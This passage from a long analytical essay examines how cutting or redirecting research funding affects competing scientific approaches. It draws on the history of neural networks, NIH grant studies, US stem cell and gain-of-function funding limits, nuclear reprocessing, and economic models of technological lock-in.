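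DARPA also played an indirect part in this. *ARPA and SCI* notes that MOSIS, a DARPA-subsidised service that made chips from researchers' designs, contributed to early graphics processors. The agency's spending on hardware may have helped neural networks more than its spending on AI did, although video game buyers paid for most of the later development.

### How the approach survived

Neighbouring sciences probably did most to keep neural network research going in the 1970s. A psychologist could publish a network that explained something about human memory even if it was useless as a product, and Minsky and Papert's theorems were no objection to it. But because work that counted as brain science did not have to compete with symbolic AI, for years few people tried to make it compete.

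Secure university posts helped researchers keep working on neural networks throughout this period. Cooper, who had shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in physics for the theory of superconductivity, could study what he liked at Brown University. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun held professorships during the Canadian programme. But a permanent post pays only for the professor. Students need other funding, and without them an approach ends when its last supporters retire.

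Foreign and unusual funders that were not following DARPA's priorities filled part of that gap. They included Finnish, German, Japanese and Canadian institutions and the System Development Foundation. They did not replace all the American money that neural networks had missed, but a few dozen researchers with small computers and a steady supply of students could continue the research with little money.

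Leading research in symbolic AI had been much more expensive than research in neural networks. Its vehicles, expert-system shells and specialized computers required annual budgets in the millions, so a one-third cut changed what its laboratories could attempt. A funder can therefore do more damage to a large research approach than to a small one.

### How long the neglect lasted, and what it cost

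Forty-three years passed between the publication of *Perceptrons* and the ImageNet contest, but only part of that time was lost to neglect. The clearest loss was the wait for a training method. Paul Werbos described the essentials of back-propagation in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis, and hardly anyone took it up. If several active groups had been looking for exactly this method, someone would probably have noticed. Neglect may therefore account for up to twelve lost years before 1986.

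After 1986 the method was well known, but it faced different obstacles. Hinton's explanation, according to *ARPA and SCI*, is that computers were thousands of times too slow, data sets were thousands of times too small, and researchers were choosing poor starting weights and the wrong kind of unit.

Olazaran quotes a 1987 forecast by Terrence Sejnowski, who worked on neural networks with Hinton. Sejnowski estimated that simulating the brain would take 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 100,000 times what the largest general-purpose computer could do. The cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years, and on that trend he expected a machine that powerful to cost $3 million by about 2015.

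The same trend gives a rough idea of when the 2012 result became possible. It implies that computing was a hundred times as expensive in 2002, so six days of training would have taken 600 days for the same money. In 1992, computing would have been ten thousand times as expensive, and the training would have taken 60,000 days, or about 164 years. The real times were probably longer, because graphics cards gave better value than ordinary processors and researchers could not program them conveniently until about 2007.

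A rich sponsor might have achieved the same result in 2002 by buying a hundred times as much hardware, which would still have cost less than many DARPA contracts. It would also have needed labeled photographs. ImageNet's creators gathered theirs from the internet and paid thousands of people online to label them, which would have been much harder in 2002 and close to impossible in 1992. The sponsor would also have had to believe in neural networks when the field's own conference was rejecting papers on them.

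On these figures, better funding after 1986 might have brought the breakthrough forward by five years, or ten at most. The twelve years before 1986 may have made no difference to its date, because researchers using a training method discovered in 1974 would still have had to wait for the same computers and photographs. An earlier start might have mattered more for smaller tasks. Reading handwritten digits needed only thousands of examples and the computers of the late 1980s, so banks and post offices might have used neural networks years sooner, and the income might have paid for more research.

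## What scientists do when money for their line of research is withheld

Much of what we know about AI's funding cuts comes from the recollections, years later, of a few dozen researchers and officials. Nobody counted how many people left neural networks in the 1960s, or asked what it would have taken to keep them. Economists have measured such choices in biomedicine, where public funders keep detailed grant records and nearly all results appear in indexed journals. Their work suggests that scientists seldom change subject for money. Withholding money does reduce work on a subject, but for how long depends on who else is willing to fund it.

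### The price of a small change of subject

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most of its projects through open competitions in which scientists propose their own topics. It also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for topics the agency chooses. NIH staff say they often use these requests to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used the requests to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on.

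The data cover more than 20 million pairs, each with one scientist and one request. On average, the chance that the scientist applied was about one in 1,800.

To measure how far a request lay from a scientist's earlier publications, Myers used the method by which the National Library of Medicine finds related articles. It gives every topic in a document a weight, which rises with the number of mentions and falls with how common the topic is in the whole literature. The similarity of documents *a* and *b* is the sum, over all topics, of the two weights multiplied together:

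Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*a*) × *w*(*b*)

Each weight is proportional to 1/√*f*, where *f* is the topic's frequency, so a shared topic counts in proportion to 1/*f*. A topic that is a hundred times rarer counts a hundred times as much, because two papers that both mention the Zika virus probably have more in common than two that both mention cells.

Scientists were far more likely to apply when a request resembled their earlier work. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. More money also made scientists more likely to apply, but in the eight versions of Myers's model that put both factors on a common scale, a standard deviation of similarity had three to nine times the effect of a standard deviation of money.

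Myers then estimated how much money it takes to move scientists across this distance. If scientists could change topic freely, they would apply to whichever competition offered the better return until its advantage disappeared. So if applicants to the requests can still expect more money than applicants to the open competitions, the difference should reflect how hard it is to change topic. It may also reflect a dislike of requests for other reasons, which would distort the estimate. On this reasoning, moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected grant money. Expected money is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a one-in-ten chance of $1 million is worth $100,000. The NIH could quadruple that by raising the chance to four in ten or the grant to $4 million.

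One standard deviation is a small change in research topic. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The fourfold increase in funding would get this scientist to test a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV next, instead of a dengue vaccine, with both tests still in rhesus monkeys. Going from symbolic AI to neural networks was surely a bigger change.

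The figure may not apply to AI. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000 and suits only some kinds of work, while an AI researcher can often run a different kind of program on the same computer. But specialised knowledge and taste also keep scientists in their line of research, and AI researchers have plenty of both. The SRI group took months to settle on a new subject, even though its neural network grant was ending.

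Bigger grants do not seem to make scientists much more adventurous. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes a survey in which researchers imagined receiving a grant of $100,000 to $2 million for two to ten years, with the size and length set at random. They picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make, from a list that included riskier projects and projects less related to their current work. The size and length of the grant had only small effects on their answers. The grants were hypothetical, and researchers may behave differently with real ones.

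Funders can also overestimate how much they have changed research. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares the stated plans of European and American health projects with their later publications. Strategic funding clearly changed the funded projects but changed their publications less, much as the Mansfield Amendment changed ARPA's paperwork more than its research.

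Myers also found that the requests attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

### Why losing money is different from being offered it

All of this evidence concerns offers of funding. Scientists who ignored an NIH request for applications could stay on their topic without penalty because they could still enter the open competition, whereas scientists whose grants end have to respond in some way.

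Suppose that staying on her present topic is worth $300,000 a year more to a scientist than moving to a neighbouring one. If a funder offers her an extra $200,000 a year to move, she declines. If the funder cancels her grant instead, her main choices are to move or to look for another sponsor, and finding one is worth up to $300,000 a year to her in effort and inconvenience. The same preference that led her to decline the offer now gives her a reason to get around the cut. If there is no other sponsor, however, the cut makes her move even though the offer did not.

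Cutting scientists' funding should have a larger effect than offering them the same amount to change topics when other funding is scarce, and perhaps a smaller effect when it is plentiful. A cut also gives the funder less control over what scientists work on next. With an offer, the funder chooses the new topic, but after a cut, scientists will probably move to the closest topic that someone will fund, which may not be the rival approach. Bernard Widrow, for example, moved from neural networks to signal processing rather than to symbolic AI.

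Unlike established scientists, students have not yet invested in equipment or a reputation. A funding cut that lasts long enough may have most of its effect by making the subject look like a bad career to them.

### The American limit on stem cell research

James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998 with money from Geron, a biotechnology company. The group couldn't use federal money because extracting the cells destroys an embryo, and a 1995 law barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. The cells are attractive for research and possible treatments because they can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types.

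In August 2000 the NIH announced that it would pay for research on cells that others had already extracted, and asked for proposals. The new administration of George W. Bush put those proposals on hold, and on 9 August 2001 it announced a compromise. Federal money could pay for research on stem cell lines (self-renewing populations of cells) that existed by that date, but not for creating or studying newer ones. Private, state and local money remained unrestricted, but a scientist who used it for newer lines had to keep that work physically and organisationally separate from anything federally funded. The limit on federal funding was a serious handicap because mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines and few were of any use for treating patients.

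The Clinton administration had never made a grant in the field, so scientists had no existing federal funding to lose. The first federal money arrived under the restrictive policy, with much tighter limits than they had expected.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting the papers that cited 16 important early articles on the cells. They compared stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that American researchers had also pioneered in 1998 and that nobody had restricted. To account for the general growth of science abroad, they measured how far the American share of stem cell papers fell relative to the American share of RNA interference papers.

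On this measure, American output was 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001, 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below from 2004 to 2007. The low point came in 2003, and by 2007 the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The figure for 2001 is suspiciously large. The policy came in August, and papers in this field took six months to a year to appear, so the announcement can hardly have halved that year's output. Furman and colleagues point to the uncertainty after the 2000 election, which may explain part of the drop. The later figures are easier to believe, although they come from a small set of early articles and exclude any research with an entirely new starting point.

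The result also depends on the comparison. Compared with other stem cell research, such as work with adult or animal cells, American embryonic research fell behind only in 2002 and 2003. The economists distrusted this comparison because scientists could easily move from one kind of stem cell to the other. But if many Americans had done so, the gap should have looked wider, not narrower. The United States may have been losing ground in stem cells generally, or the dispute may have discouraged people from the other stem cell work too. Either way, there is little sign here that the unrestricted research gained much from the limit.

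Vakili, McGahan and colleagues later found even less damage. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), they examined 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published from 1999 to 2010. Americans contributed 34 per cent of these papers, compared with 29 per cent of other stem cell papers in the same years and 34 per cent of papers on RNA interference. The researchers concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total.

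The two results can be reconciled. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers worldwide in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. The field grew quickly after that, so a severe American shortfall in the early years would barely show in a twelve-year total. The total matters more to a funder who only wants to reduce the amount of research done over a decade, but an early shortfall might be enough for one who wants a rival to overtake.

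The creation of new cell lines, which the policy targeted, did decline. Vakili and colleagues cite an estimate that the American contribution to this work was about 6 per cent lower than to embryonic stem cell research as a whole. But this work made up less than a tenth of the field's papers, and Americans often continued it with foreign partners.

### Donors, states and foreign partners

The recovery began in the richest universities. Furman and colleagues found that the 25 leading American universities lost about 33 per cent of their expected output on average, and other American institutions about 46 per cent. The leading universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely. The others had still not quite recovered when the study ended in 2007.

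Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. In 2009 the institute distributed $15.6 million in research grants, partly from a five-year, $25 million grant by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Several Harvard scientists ran two laboratories so that federally funded equipment never touched the newer cells. Cornell, Stanford and a few other institutions also received pledges of more than $10 million each. Nobody has a precise total, but private money in the years after 2001 seems to have roughly matched federal money, which came to about $24 million in 2005.

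State governments offered larger sums but took longer. New Jersey made the first state research grants in December 2005, after the recovery had started. According to Vakili and colleagues, the states provided $250 million in 2007, nearly three times what the NIH spent on the field in 2008. Furman and colleagues report that only a small part of the money approved by the states had become research grants by then. Consistent with this delay, paper output followed similar paths in states that funded the research and states that did not until about 2007, when it rose sharply in the states with funding and declined in the others. By the end of the decade, California alone accounted for 30 per cent of American papers.

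American scientists also worked more with colleagues abroad. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers by Americans alone were affected more. Vakili and colleagues found that Americans in this field worked with partners from permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners from restrictive ones. In other stem cell research and RNA interference, the ratio was 1.5.

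Scientists and officials in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them a real chance to make a difference in the field. The American limit may therefore have attracted foreign money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

Legal bans had a much clearer effect than the funding limit. Scientists can replace a lost grant with other money, but that doesn't make banned research legal. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, as restrictive, typically because their laws prohibited some or all research on human embryonic stem cells. From 1999 to 2010, these countries produced only 11 per cent of papers on those cells, compared with 28 per cent of other stem cell papers. The comparison is rough, because public disapproval may have discouraged scientists there even without a law.

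In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto found an alternative that needs no embryos, turning adult mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones. In 2007 both his group and Thomson's did the same with human cells. The restrictions certainly gave people a reason to look for such a method, but the first success came from Japan, not from Americans whom the 2001 policy had displaced. Yamanaka's group also chose which genes to try largely from what was known about embryonic stem cells, so the alternative might have come later if a funder had managed to stop embryonic research altogether.

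### Pausing research on more dangerous viruses

The stem cell limit was a response to moral objections, but the American government withheld money from gain-of-function research because it thought the work might be dangerous. Gain-of-function experiments give a microbe new or stronger abilities, and the controversial ones make viruses deadlier or easier to spread.

News emerged in 2011 that two NIH-funded groups, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the experiments showed which changes to watch for in wild viruses. Critics feared that such a virus could escape and start a pandemic. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this work for about a year from January 2012.

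In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The NIH halted 21 projects, then exempted 10 of them, some because they were needed to develop vaccines or treatments. It ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. The two laboratories at the centre of the dispute, led by Kawaoka and Fouchier, waited about four years before reviewers approved further work in 2018.

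These scientists had no obvious counterpart to Harvard's donors. Few patients' groups or drug companies want to pay for a more transmissible flu virus, and few laboratories can handle one safely. The NIH was also still willing to fund plenty of the affected scientists' other virus research. There were too few projects for the kind of measurement Furman and colleagues made, but the work seems mostly to have been postponed rather than moved elsewhere.

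Some related research continued because it fell outside the definition. The NIH was paying EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit organisation, for research on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 the agency asked whether the pause covered experiments that combined parts of different bat viruses. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and the NIH agreed, on condition that work stop if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Whether those experiments should have counted as gain-of-function research is still in dispute. A funder that targets an AI paradigm would face the same difficulty, because researchers would argue about which systems belonged to it while their grants depended on the answer.

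On 5 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order that again restricted the field by ending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in others without adequate oversight. It also suspended such research elsewhere until officials had written a stricter policy. The order covers any infectious agent or toxin, so it is much broader than the 2014 pause. In the summer of 2025 the NIH identified dozens of projects that it might cover, including some on tuberculosis.

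The 2025 order also makes it harder to replace federal money with other funding. A university subject to the stem cell policy could accept private money and build a second laboratory. The 2025 order requires institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences to certify that they do not take part in or fund the research it covers in countries without adequate oversight. A violation can make them ineligible for federal life science grants for up to five years. The government can thus discourage work that it does not pay for, as ARPA did with neural networks.

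### The retreat from plutonium

Reprocessing means dissolving used reactor fuel and separating out the plutonium, which can be used in new fuel or in bombs. A breeder reactor produces more plutonium than it consumes, so a power industry based on breeders would need large-scale reprocessing. In the early 1970s American officials expected breeders to replace ordinary reactors because they thought uranium would run short.

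India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. On 7 April 1977 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would defer commercial reprocessing indefinitely and postpone the commercial use of breeder reactors. A nearly complete private reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, would receive no federal help. Carter hoped other countries would follow.

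However, American commercial reprocessing was already in trouble when Carter's decision ended it, and had yet to show it could work. The only plant ever to operate, at West Valley in New York, had closed in 1972. General Electric had given up on another in Illinois in 1974 without processing any fuel.

The breeder programme took longer to stop. Carter tried to cancel its main project, a demonstration reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, but Congress kept paying for it until 1983, by which time it had cost more than $1.5 billion. President Ronald Reagan lifted the ban on commercial reprocessing in 1981, but no company offered to run a plant. Uranium had turned out to be cheap, and utilities were cancelling reactors. Smaller breeder research continued in Idaho until 1994, and the government kept reprocessing fuel to make plutonium for weapons throughout the 1980s.

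Other countries mostly carried on despite Carter's example. France expanded its reprocessing plant at La Hague, and Britain opened a new one at Sellafield in 1994. Foreign electricity companies, especially Japanese and German ones, paid for much of both projects. France also built Superphénix, the largest breeder reactor ever to operate, and Japan and the Soviet Union built breeders of their own. Washington had more success when it put direct pressure on allies that depended on it for their defence. South Korea and Taiwan both gave up plans for reprocessing in the 1970s as a result.

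Money from abroad sustained work on breeder reactors, but ordinary reactors running on fresh uranium remained the standard almost everywhere. Superphénix produced power only intermittently and closed in the late 1990s. Japan's Monju reactor had a sodium leak in 1995, the year it first supplied electricity, and hardly ran again. The Soviet breeders did better, and one that started in 1980 was still producing power more than forty years later.

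The funder came closest to getting what it wanted in this case, at least at home. But the price of uranium probably mattered more than the policy. If breeders had been cheaper than ordinary reactors, American companies would have had a strong reason to accept Reagan's invitation in 1981.

### What made replacement quick or slow

Cost was one reason for the differences. A single donor could pay for a stem cell laboratory, and a university could set one up in a few years. A reprocessing plant cost hundreds of millions of dollars before it handled any fuel, so only governments and large utilities could take over.

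Expected benefits seem to have mattered at least as much. Donors funded stem cell research because they hoped for treatments for diseases such as diabetes, and states did so because they hoped for an industry. Nobody expected to earn anything from making viruses more dangerous. Foreign governments paid for work on plutonium while they believed uranium would run short, and most lost interest when it did not. High costs did not deter them as long as they expected the investment to pay off.

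Scientists also found substitutes more quickly where others already had the skills. Before 2001, only a handful of laboratories could isolate and maintain human embryonic stem cells, but several were in Israel, Australia, Singapore and Britain. American scientists could work with them immediately, and the number of joint papers recovered before state money arrived.

Even so, other funding never replaced the withheld money immediately. The best American universities had rich donors, a fashionable subject and full legal freedom to use private money, but they still fell behind for about two years, and the country as a whole took until about 2007 to catch up. If a rival approach had been only a year or two behind, and the restriction had not slowed it as well, it might have taken the lead in that time.

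## When an early lead becomes permanent

American stem cell research fell behind for several years, then recovered once funding arrived from other sources. If a rival field had overtaken it in the meantime, it might have regained the lead as it recovered. A funder who wants a lasting change needs the new leader to stay ahead after money returns to the old one. Whether it stays ahead depends largely on how much an approach gains from being popular.

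### A model of competing technologies

A technology has increasing returns if each new user makes it more valuable to the next. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur describes an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Neither side is better, but once enough drivers happen to keep left, everyone else has to follow. Economists have argued about the paper since Arthur published a revised version in 1989.

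In Arthur's model, people adopt one of two technologies, A or B. They choose one at a time, in random order, and can't switch later. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but they also care how many others have already adopted each one. In AI, an adopter might be a laboratory choosing an approach for its next project.

Suppose the natural preference is worth 1 and each earlier adopter adds 0.1. Someone who prefers B will still choose A if

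0.1 × *n*(A) > 0.1 × *n*(B) + 1,

where *n* is the number of earlier adopters. This is true once A leads by more than 10. From then on both kinds of adopter choose A, its lead grows every time, and B never gets another adopter. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 10 ahead. Until then the lead goes up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game. One side locks in after 121 adopters on average, and each has an even chance of being the winner.

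Suppose a funder stops supporting A, which reduces A's value to every new adopter. If A leads by 20, its popularity is worth an extra 2. Someone who prefers B gives up 1 by choosing A, so A is still the better choice by 1, and the reduction must exceed 1 before they choose B. Someone who prefers A gains 2 from its popularity and 1 from the preference, so the reduction must exceed 3.

| A's lead | Penalty needed to win back those who prefer B | Penalty needed to move those who prefer A |
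|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | more than 1 |
| 20 | more than 1 | more than 3 |
| 50 | more than 4 | more than 6 |
| 100 | more than 9 | more than 11 |

Winning back the people who prefer B only reopens the contest. With A ahead by 20 and a penalty of 1.5, people again choose the paradigm they prefer. But A locks in again if its lead grows by six, while everyone turns to B only if that lead shrinks by 16. B's chance of winning is therefore 6 in 22, or about 27 per cent.

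A penalty above 3 sends everyone to B immediately, but the funder has to keep it in place. If the funder removes it after five adopters, A still leads by 15 and everyone goes back to A. B is safe only after 31 adopters, when it leads by 11.

A much smaller penalty is enough at the start. When neither side has adopters, a lasting penalty of 0.5 on A raises B's chance of winning from 50 to about 73 per cent. The same penalty has no effect once A leads by 20. Redirecting funding also requires a smaller cut to A than withdrawing it, because adopters compare the two technologies. Moving 0.5 from A to B has the same effect as a penalty of 1 on A.

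Arthur argued that a small government subsidy will not revive a technology that has dropped out, and that a large one may drive out the leader instead of creating a balance between the two. He concluded that a government with a clear favourite should support it from the outset, but warned that a technology's eventual value can be hard to judge, as in the dispute over solar energy subsidies.

The model is much simpler than a real field because it assumes that adopters can't delay their choice to see what others do, and that nobody owns either technology. It also assumes that a technology's benefit keeps growing as more people adopt it, whereas in AI the tenth laboratory to adopt a method probably helps the others more than the ten-thousandth does. Arthur noted that if the benefits level off, two technologies may be able to share the market. The penalties in the table's last rows are therefore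 probably too high for a real field.

### Why popular AI approaches get easier to use

Computer chips are a major source of increasing returns in AI. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that a research idea may win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives.

Neural networks mostly multiply large grids of numbers. The ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s were bad at this because they handled instructions one after another and fetched data from memory through a single channel. Graphics processors can do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

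After neural networks became profitable, companies began designing chips specifically for them, such as Google's TPU. Hooker cites estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and that it pays off only if demand lasts more than three years. Chip designers therefore prefer methods that already have many users. The new chips make those methods cheaper, which attracts more users.

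Capsule networks were a new kind of neural network for recognising images, and their inventors hoped they would cope better with objects seen from different angles. In 2019, Paul Barham and Michael Isard found that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors and TPUs, because they relied on unusual operations. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on better-suited chips, and Hooker admits that this kind of question is hard to answer. The example shows that specialised chips can favour one neural network over another.

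Software has a similar effect. Lisp and Prolog, the main languages of AI until the mid-1990s, were good for writing logical rules but awkward for neural networks, so most neural network researchers had to use lower-level languages. Convenient software for neural networks became common only in the 2000s, and neural network researchers now have far more of it than symbolic researchers do.

Trained people, data, benchmarks and customers can also add to a lead. When SRI moved to symbolic AI in the 1960s, it could hire someone already trained at MIT. DARPA's speech tests later favored methods that learned from recordings. Customers add to a lead by paying for further research.

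Some of these advantages would transfer easily to a rival approach, however. A new approach that learned from text could use the same text. Customers who talk to an AI system through a chat window rarely know how it works, so a company could replace the system without losing them. Chips, software and skills are harder to reuse, especially if the rival works very differently from the current approach.

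Researchers can also influence which chips exist. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to produce it. Funders can help too, but their support may need to last a long time. Thinking Machines, which made an unusual parallel computer in the 1980s, went bankrupt after losing its DARPA funding. Hooker thought even DARPA's $1.5 billion programme for microelectronics, announced in 2018, might be far too small, because hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years to develop.

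### How submarines influenced power stations

Nuclear power is a well-known case in which early government money may have locked in one design. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Canada developed reactors that use heavy water instead, and Britain and France developed gas-cooled reactors.

Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water reactors came to dominate although people consider them inferior to other designs. Cowan attributes this to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and spent heavily on developing it for submarines. Submarines need compact reactors, while size matters much less in a power station. But by the time electricity companies began buying reactors, manufacturers had years of experience with light water and much less with other designs.

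The government spent heavily on power reactors in those years. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20 per cent of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10 per cent by the early 1960s. On average, the commission spent around 40 per cent of its research budget on power reactors, which suggests that they received roughly 4 to 8 per cent of federal research money.

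The government also limited what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident. The Department of Energy estimates that by 2005 this protection had been worth at least as much as the commission's entire research budget for civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972, though the figure is very uncertain. The protection would have helped light water most if it encouraged companies to buy reactors before rival designs were ready, even though it did not single out light water.

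The weak point in this case is the claim that light water is inferior. Engineers have decades of experience with light-water reactors and far less with most of the alternatives, whose faults may be less well known. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. That could mean the American lead had become too large to resist, or that light water was cheaper to build.

The Navy also influenced the outcome by buying one design, and it did not need to cut funding for the rival designs to do so. The case is therefore better evidence for the effect of supporting a favoured approach early than for the effect of withdrawing money from another.

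### Do better technologies win anyway?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think harmful lock-in is rare. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they accept that early choices often have lasting effects. Sometimes these do no harm, and sometimes people regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. In their view, a market has failed only if someone could have recognised a better option and arranged a switch that was worth its cost, but nobody did. The adoption of light-water reactors would probably not count as a market failure on this test, because nobody in the early 1950s could have known how the other designs would turn out.

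They also criticise a numerical example from Arthur's 1989 article. Technology A pays its first adopter 10, and the payoff rises by 1 with every ten adopters. Technology B starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after that, although B would pay more than A if the same number of people, over thirty, had adopted it instead.

Liebowitz and Margolis reply that somebody who owned B could pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money later. If the payoff changes after every tenth person, 100 adopters would gain 1,450 in total from A and 1,750 from B, so B's owner could afford to outbid A's. (They put B's total at 2,090, apparently by counting 110 people, but the argument works with either number.)

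Their best example is the home video recorder. Sony introduced Betamax in 1975, about two years before RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in the United States. The two had much the same picture quality, though people often say that Betamax was better and lost through bad luck. RCA's machine could record for four hours and Sony's for two, and buyers wanted to record films and football games. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, despite Betamax's head start.

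Markets may reward alignment less well than other advantages. Owners will subsidise a technology if they expect buyers to pay for its advantages later, as they did for longer recordings. But much of the benefit of a safer AI system would go to people who never buy it, so its owner could not charge for all of it. A paradigm that was easier to align could lose to one that was slightly more capable, even if every buyer chose sensibly.

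Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, also accept that bad outcomes may last much longer outside markets, such as where a state or an army controls the proceeds. Reactors in the 1950s and AI in the 1960s depended on military sponsors, so the history of video recorders is a poor guide to either. Today's AI companies are more like the makers of video recorders in this respect.

Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, makes a different argument that merit wins. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. He argues that researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into AI systems, which helped at first but later held them back. In his view, general methods that could use more computing power as it became cheaper eventually won. A program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion in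 1997, and search combined with learning succeeded at Go about twenty years later. Sutton sees the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision.

The history of speech recognition fits this account over several decades, but less well at the start. Sutton writes that statistical methods won the competition DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, but the most successful system, Harpy, was only partly statistical.

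If Sutton is right, a funder can delay the approach that makes best use of computing power but cannot stop it for good. But Hooker argues that cheaper computing helps a method only if it is the right kind of computing for that method. Ordinary processors improved greatly in the 1990s without making large neural networks practical. The chips that did were available because people wanted better video games, so merit alone does not explain when neural networks won.

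### Neural networks in 2026

AI research stopped becoming more varied even before chatbots succeeded. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) measured the range of topics in papers posted online. The range grew while deep learning was spreading to new uses, then levelled off and perhaps began to shrink. Companies worked on fewer topics than universities. Elite American universities that often worked with companies also studied a comparatively narrow range of topics, and smaller institutions may have preserved some of the variety.

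These figures are too old to show the effect of the boom that followed. They also don't show whether researchers crowded into an approach because it was locked in or because it was better.

Whether neural networks are locked in depends on what would replace them. Most leading language models use a kind of neural network called a transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion. A text diffusion model starts with a garbled passage and improves many words at once, while an ordinary language model writes one word at a time.

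Text diffusion, however, does not need specialized chips. In 2025 the start-up Inception Labs released Mercury, a diffusion model that ran very fast on Nvidia's standard AI chips, and Google demonstrated an experimental diffusion model. Mercury also uses a transformer internally. Developers could probably switch to an approach like this without giving up much of their equipment or expertise, so the usual way of generating text does not look locked in.

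Sutton expects a bigger change. In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that systems which learn continually from their own experience could overtake language models, which depend on what people have written. Patel thought language models could be the starting point for such systems. Under either view, the successor could still be a neural network running on much the same chips. In that case, a funder who wanted to move away from neural networks because they are hard to understand would have gained little.

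Switching to a paradigm without neural networks, such as programs whose rules people can read and check, would be much harder. It would involve all the switching costs that Google DeepMind's researchers described, including those of unsuitable data centres and a workforce with the wrong skills.

The leading approach in AI has changed before. Statistical methods overtook hand-written rules in the 1990s, and neural networks overtook statistical methods after 2012. But the earlier approaches had no worldwide industry building chips and data centres for them.

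Neural networks as a whole are therefore probably locked in against a modest funding cut, though no one can say how much of their lead comes from merit. They are more vulnerable to a rival that does much better at work people will pay for. In Arthur's model, if every adopter preferred B by 5, rather than half of them preferring it by 1, B could overcome any lead smaller than 50 without a penalty on A.

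## Estimating what would have happened without a cut

A rival can win only if a cut delays the leading approach by more than its lead. Nobody can observe that delay directly, but economists have several methods to estimate it, which they have used mostly on American medical research.

### Why before-and-after comparison fails

Comparing a field's output before and after a cut usually gives the wrong estimate of the cut's effect, because funders tend to cut fields that are already disappointing them. Bernard Widrow, for example, left neural networks because his group was stuck, and he might well have left even if his grant had been bigger.

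Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year and its main method has stopped producing results. Even with steady funding, its output would fall to 70. The funder notices the trouble and cuts the budget, and output falls to 60. The cut reduced output by only 10 papers, but a before-and-after comparison would put the reduction at 40.

Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, writes the problem as an equation. In simplified form it is

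log(output) = *a* + *β* × log(money) + promise + chance,

where *β* is the effect of money and *a* is a constant for each field. The funder can judge a field's promise by reading proposals and talking to researchers, but promise does not appear in any data set. If the funder gives more money to promising fields, money and promise rise and fall together, and a simple comparison credits money with the effects of both.

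The same mistake can hide a loss. SIGART's membership grew in the 1970s, which is good evidence that AI did not collapse, but AI might have grown faster with more money.

### Comparison with fields that kept their money

Difference-in-differences compares the change in the field that lost money with the change over the same years in a similar field that did not:

effect = (A after − A before) − (C after − C before),

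where C is the comparison field. Anything that affects both fields equally, such as growth in the number of universities, drops out. Furman, Murray and Stern used a version of this method when they compared stem cell research with RNA interference.

The method assumes that without the cut the two fields would have followed parallel trends. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the fields moved together before the cut. Similar earlier trends make the assumption more plausible but don't prove it, because one field may have run into a technical obstacle just as the money stopped.

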